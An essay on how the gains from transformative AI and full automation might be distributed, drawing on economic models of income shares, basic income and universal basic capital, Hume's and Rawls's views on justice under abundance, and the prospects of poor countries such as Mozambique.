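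Despite the risk of a crash, there is still a good argument for the public to own AI shares in particular. If AI replaces workers on a large scale, their wages will fall just when the companies that replaced them are doing well, so shares in those companies would work like insurance, paying most when people need it most. An American accountant who lost her job might get 3,000 dollars a year from the fund instead of 1,000. The fund would pay nothing to a call-centre worker in Manila who lost her job to the same software, even though she would need the insurance more.

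## An economy in which machines do all the work

A call-centre worker in Manila who loses her job to software may find another, but economists also model an extreme case in which machines do every valuable task better than people and hardly anyone can live on a wage. The owners of the machines would be richer than anyone has ever been, while most other people would have little to sell. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports that forecasts of AI's effect on employment range from negligible to catastrophic, so this case is a possibility rather than a prediction.

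### Who receives the income

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, start from the idea that production takes both hardware and instructions. The hardware, or physical capital, includes computers and robots as well as buildings and older machinery. The instructions come from human thinking (H) and AI software (A), which together make up the total cognitive input (S). One formula they suggest is:

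S = (βH^ω + (1 − β)A^ω)^(1/ω)

Here β is the weight on human thinking, and ω measures how easily software can replace it. The work requires both people and software if ω is below zero, but software can do the work alone if ω is above zero.

Suppose β is one half and pay follows contribution. There are 100 units of human thinking, while software grows from 100 units to 9,900. If ω is −1, S rises only from 100 to 198 and can never pass 200, because people are the bottleneck. People then receive 99 percent of what the economy pays for cognitive work. If ω is 1, S rises from 100 to 5,000 and people receive 1 percent.

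Growiec and colleagues compare three scenarios. People may go on using AI as a tool, AI may do some essential tasks by itself, or AI may do all of them. When AI does only some, workers move to the remaining tasks, where they are scarce and well paid. In the long run, income is divided roughly as follows:

| Scenario | Workers | Owners of physical capital | Owners of AI software |
|---|---|---|---|
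| AI as a tool | A stable part | A stable part | Almost nothing, after early gains |
| AI does some essential tasks alone | A stable part | A stable part | Almost nothing, after gains that may last longer |
| AI does all essential tasks | Almost nothing | Almost everything | Almost nothing, perhaps after very large gains |

Software eventually earns little because its owner can copy a program almost for free, whereas a second data centre costs about as much as the first. This result is less certain than the others, because a company that alone owned the best model might be able to keep charging a high price for it.

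Few people own much of the capital that would earn nearly all income if machines did all the work. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) uses the Gini coefficient to describe inequality, where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything. In the United States, the coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and apparently well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. About 42 percent of Americans own no shares. Many have a house, but an ordinary house doesn't help produce chips or robots.

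### Policies that keep working

Growiec and colleagues conclude that, under full automation, only policies aimed at physical capital will reduce inequality for long. The most promising is universal basic capital, which gives everyone a stake in the machines but does not let them sell it. Payments from this stake rise automatically as the machines earn more. On this account, a public fund ought to own data centres and robots as well as the companies that develop AI models.

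A tax on capital can pay for a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. This has a similar effect on incomes to spreading ownership of capital, but it leaves ownership concentrated. The owners would have reasons to hide their capital, move it abroad or lobby for smaller payments. Governments could instead sell permits to build computers and robots, which would be harder to evade because builders would have to pay before the machines existed. A tax on consumption would reduce inequality less, since it doesn't single out income from capital. A tax on each use of an AI model might work well at first but would eventually raise little, because software's share of income would shrink.

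Growiec and colleagues warn that a basic income fixed in money terms would quickly become irrelevant in a growing economy. They don't say how much inequality is acceptable, but their advice depends on whether people have a floor claim or a share claim. Suppose everyone receives 5,000 dollars a year while average income rises from 20,000 to 200,000 dollars and prices stay the same. The payment falls from a quarter of average income to a fortieth, so it does less and less to reduce inequality, but it still buys as much food as before. People therefore have a complaint if they are entitled to a share of the gains, but not if they are entitled only to subsistence.

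### When AI could pay for a basic income

Long before machines do all the work, governments may ask whether AI could fund a basic income. Nayebi (2026), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, calculates how productive AI would have to become to pay each American adult about 12,000 dollars a year, a total of 11 percent of the country's output. Nayebi assumes that machines can do a fixed 42 percent of tasks and that AI creates no new jobs. Nayebi also assumes that running AI safely and legally uses up 60 percent of the income it earns, and that the government collects 14.5 percent of the rest, based on the effective federal corporate tax rate.

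Nayebi finds that AI would have to make automated tasks about 5.6 times as productive as they are today, or 3.2 times if the government collected a third of the income after costs. For a payment of 5 percent of output, these thresholds fall to about 3.3 and 1.9.

The figure of 5.6 is inconsistent with Nayebi's equations. A government that collects 14.5 percent of the remaining 40 percent gets 5.8 percent of the income from automated capital. To raise 11 percent of output, it would need that income to equal 190 percent of output, which is impossible. So on these assumptions no AI, however productive, could fund the larger payment at today's tax rate. The figure of 3.2 is possible, but it requires automated capital to earn 83 percent of output. The correction strengthens Nayebi's main conclusion that better AI will not fund broad payments unless governments can collect enough of the profits.

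Nayebi also warns that the equations cannot determine who should receive the money. Workers, users, writers, miners and researchers in many countries may have helped create it, so the country that hosts or taxes an AI company does not have the only legitimate claim. The 11 percent is only a benchmark, and Nayebi does not argue that anyone is entitled to it.

### What growth does to a claim

If the yearly cost of keeping everyone above a minimum stays fixed, it takes a smaller share of world output as output grows. The cash scheme that Sahoo and colleagues costed would take about 0.3 percent of output today, and 0.03 percent if output grew tenfold. A claim to a fixed share of output would take the same percentage however much output grew.

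The table compares such a floor with a hypothetical claim to 5 percent of the gains, divided among everyone alive. The figures are based on current world output of 110 trillion dollars and a population of 8.2 billion, and they count all growth as a gain from AI.

| World output | Cost of the floor as part of output | Cost of the floor as part of the gains | Yearly payment per person from 5 percent of the gains |
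|---|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 0.15 percent | 0.3 percent | about $670 |
| 10 times today's | 0.03 percent | about 0.03 percent | about $6,000 |
| 100 times today's | 0.003 percent | about 0.003 percent | about $66,000 |

Growth therefore makes it harder to justify refusing to fund the floor. A finance minister who declines to spend 0.3 percent of output on poor foreigners can at least argue that schools at home need the money, which would be hard to argue about 0.003 percent. But as the economy grows, the floor also justifies taking a smaller share of the gains. In the tenfold economy, the owners of the machines could pay for the whole scheme and keep more than 99.9 percent of their gains.

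If the reason for sharing AI fortunes is that people are hungry, a bigger fortune supports giving the poor a smaller percentage of it, although people often assume that it supports a bigger one. Singer's strong principle is an exception because it can require the rich to keep giving even after everyone has the minimum, but it gives nobody a right to the money.

Full automation would also weaken the owners' case for keeping the rest. Trammell and Patel point out that there would be little need to reward hard work and enterprise if machines provided both. After a generation or two, most of the income would go to heirs. High taxes on capital would still slow growth, perhaps more than they do today, because growth would depend on how much people saved and invested in more machines. Even if an heir in California does not deserve her income from robots, it does not follow that the farmer in Mozambique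 is entitled to it.

### Whether the floor stays cheap

The calculation holds *F* constant, but full automation would raise *F* by taking away wages. Today's floor is cheap because most people earn their own living and even very poor people have some income. Paying everyone 3 dollars a day would cost about 9 trillion dollars a year, in the dollars that the World Bank uses for its poverty line. That is ten times the cost of paying only the 811 million people now in extreme poverty, but still less than 10 percent of present world output. In an economy ten times as large, it would be less than 1 percent of output, which is affordable but far more than 0.03 percent.

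Land and energy might become more expensive too. According to Trammell and Patel, owners of natural resources receive about 5 percent of world income. They expect this share to stay low for a long time but eventually to approach 100 percent if solar panels and robot factories fill the world. A field that now grows maize might then be worth far more as a site for solar panels, and the price of maize would rise unless machines could grow food on less land. If *F* and output both rose tenfold, the floor would still cost 0.3 percent of output. If *F* grew faster than output, affluence would make the floor harder to provide. But machines may make houses, medicine and schooling much cheaper, so *F* could also fall.

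People may also come to expect more than 3 dollars a day. Bostrom and colleagues imagine giving everyone 40,000 dollars a year as well as futuristic health care and entertainment. They calculate that the world economy would have to be 50 to 75 times as large as in 2017 for this to cost 5 percent of output. That is about six doublings, which would take about two centuries at the pace of the past century, when output per person doubled roughly every 35 years. They think advanced AI could make this growth much faster.

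A minimum of 40,000 dollars goes well beyond subsistence. Some increase is reasonable, because a person may need a phone to see a doctor once every clinic takes appointments by phone. But if a government defined the minimum as half the average income, it would take a large and roughly constant part of output however rich the world became, so it would in effect be a share claim. Its supporters would have to explain why people are entitled to more whenever others get richer, and they could not do that by appealing to hunger or illness.

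### Why a little generosity might be enough

Bostrom and colleagues ask how people with different moral views should change their policies if AI made the world enormously rich, without trying to settle how much the rich owe. A poor state that gives 0.1 percent of its output in aid makes little difference, but an extremely rich state might give everyone in the world an excellent life with the same share. It might then matter little whether the rich state gave 0.1 or 10 percent, but giving nothing would be terrible. Bostrom and colleagues call the minimal generosity they hope for "epsilon-magnanimity", after the letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity.

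This argument can appeal to people who care very little about strangers. Someone who would not give up a holiday to feed a village might well give up a millionth of a vast fortune. It can also appeal to people who are unsure whether they owe anything, since paying would cost them almost nothing and refusing might be a serious wrong. But a low cost does not by itself create a duty. A billionaire who refuses to give another billionaire her spare yacht may be unkind, but she does not owe it to him, even if she would never miss it.

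The argument also works only for things people can have enough of, such as food and medicine. A tiny fraction of the world's wealth cannot satisfy everyone's wish for political influence or the best beach. A person with a comfortable guaranteed income could still have no say in any decision the machines' owners made. Even minimal generosity may not survive, since rich countries cut their aid in 2025 while their economies were growing. Bostrom and colleagues themselves want a guaranteed level of sharing well above zero.

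They suggest that one way to get such a guarantee is to agree on it before anyone knows who will win. Since an extra dollar matters less to people the richer they are, most investors and governments should prefer a certain share of the gains to a small chance of getting them all. This works like mutual insurance, and it gives the United States and China a reason to make a deal with each other, and perhaps with Europe. Mozambique has almost no chance of owning the leading AI companies, so it has little to offer in return for a place in the scheme. A better reason to include Mozambique is the risk that AI imposes on everyone.

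### Justice when there is plenty

If machines could make more than anyone wanted, perhaps nobody would need to ask who was entitled to what. In *Of Justice*, the philosopher David Hume imagines that nature has given people such "profuse abundance" that everyone has whatever they could desire without working for it. He argues that justice would then serve no purpose, because rules about property are pointless if I can replace whatever you take from me by stretching out my hand. In a passage from his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, reprinted in *Justice and Property*, Hume argues that unlimited generosity would make justice just as useless.

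In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls largely follows Hume in holding that questions of justice arise under moderate scarcity, when there is too little for everyone to have all they want but enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Someone might conclude that distributive justice will no longer apply once AI has made the world rich enough.

Everyone has plenty in Hume's example, but full automation does not guarantee that. Trammell and Patel describe a desert where a small group of people own all the oases. The owners have more water than they can drink, but a traveller with no money is as thirsty as he would be in a drought. If the owners kept digging until the desert became a swamp, water would cost almost nothing and Hume's condition would hold, at least for water. Machines might make many goods nearly free in the same way. But food would still need land and energy, and a person with no income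 could not buy it even if it were cheap.

If an owner is right that there is so much bread that justice no longer matters, she has no reason to stop the farmer from taking a loaf. If she calls the police, she is relying on a rule of property, and the farmer may ask what justifies it. Hume's argument therefore removes her right to exclude him along with his right to a share.

In the same essay, Hume imagines creatures so much weaker than us that they could never make us feel their resentment. He concludes that we should treat them gently but would owe them no justice. People whose work nobody needs, and who could not resist an army of robots, might be in the same position. Automation could then end their claims of justice by making them powerless, even if they were starving. That is a good reason to reject this part of Hume's theory. A baby cannot make anyone fear its resentment either, but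 a parent who lets it starve does it an injustice.

### Countries that own few machines

Poor countries have usually caught up by importing equipment and methods that made their plentiful labour more productive. Trammell and Patel argue that this catch-up will slow or stop once machines no longer need workers. Incomes per person across countries would then stay roughly proportional to the capital each country had at the start.

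Something similar could happen well before full automation. In *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI*, Benzell and Ye (2024) model 17 regions in which businesses choose whether to adopt new technology. They assume that automation shifts income from workers to capital ten times as fast as it would otherwise. By 2050 in their simulation, American output is 71 percent higher than it would have been, but world output is almost unchanged. Businesses in regions with cheap labour and expensive capital gain little from automating, so they delay. Investors move their money to the countries that have automated, and borrowing becomes more expensive everywhere.

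*The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, 2026) uses a version of the same model with newer population forecasts. Income per person in sub-Saharan Africa was 5.9 percent of the American level in 2017. In the paper's projections, it falls to 4.6 percent by 2100 if automation continues at its recent pace, and to 1.6 percent with transformative AI. Incomes in the region could still rise in absolute terms. If American income per person grew fivefold, 1.6 percent of it would be about a third more than people in the region had in 2017. The projections depend on hundreds of assumptions, including that American technology stays ahead of China's all century.

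If the model is right, part of America's gain by 2050 would come at the expense of growth elsewhere. This may not wrong anyone. Investors are entitled to put their money where it earns most, and Mozambique has no right to it, just as a shopkeeper has no right to customers who prefer the shop next door. But a government that knows its policies will draw investment away from desperately poor countries cannot disregard their poverty.

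These countries could not easily make up the loss by taxing AI. Benzell and Ye find that a country that raises corporate tax by itself to pay for a basic income could make all its citizens worse off, because businesses would leave. Full automation would make leaving easier, since a robot factory does not need to be near skilled workers. It would also make leaving faster. Trammell and Patel consider an investor who has equal amounts in two countries and sends all new investment to the one with lower taxes. If capital earns 5 percent a year, the lower-tax country will hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade. If capital earns 100 percent, this takes no more than a year.

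A country that only buys AI services has even less to tax. Nayebi suggests that it could withhold tax from payments to foreign suppliers and work with other governments to audit them. That might help the Philippines, whose banks and hospitals would probably buy a lot of AI, but it would raise little in a country too poor to buy much. Taxing minerals is more promising because nobody can move a mine abroad. In South Africa, for example, however, foreigners already own about half of the natural resources. Growiec and colleagues note that foreign ownership of machines can make a country look more equal because the richest owners live elsewhere.

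Windfall Trust's *The Missing Institution* adds that such countries lack the political leverage to demand a share of the gains. Until now, poor countries could at least offer their labour. If rich countries stopped needing it, they might trade much less with poor ones. An argument like Beitz's, which bases claims to a share on economic interdependence, would then lose force just as the gains became largest. The Norwegian translator would keep her claim for work that companies had already used, but people born after full automation may contribute nothing.

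If incomes come to depend on who owned capital at the start, an early stake may be worth more to a poor country than a promise of later aid. Suppose Mozambique owned 0.1 percent of the world's capital when machines took over the work, and that it earned the same return as other owners and saved the same share of its income. It would continue to receive about 0.1 percent of world income. If the world economy were ten times as large as today's, that would be about 1.1 trillion dollars a year, or roughly 30,000 dollars for each of Mozambique's present inhabitants. Mozambique could not buy this stake out of its own income, so other countries or companies would have to provide most of it.
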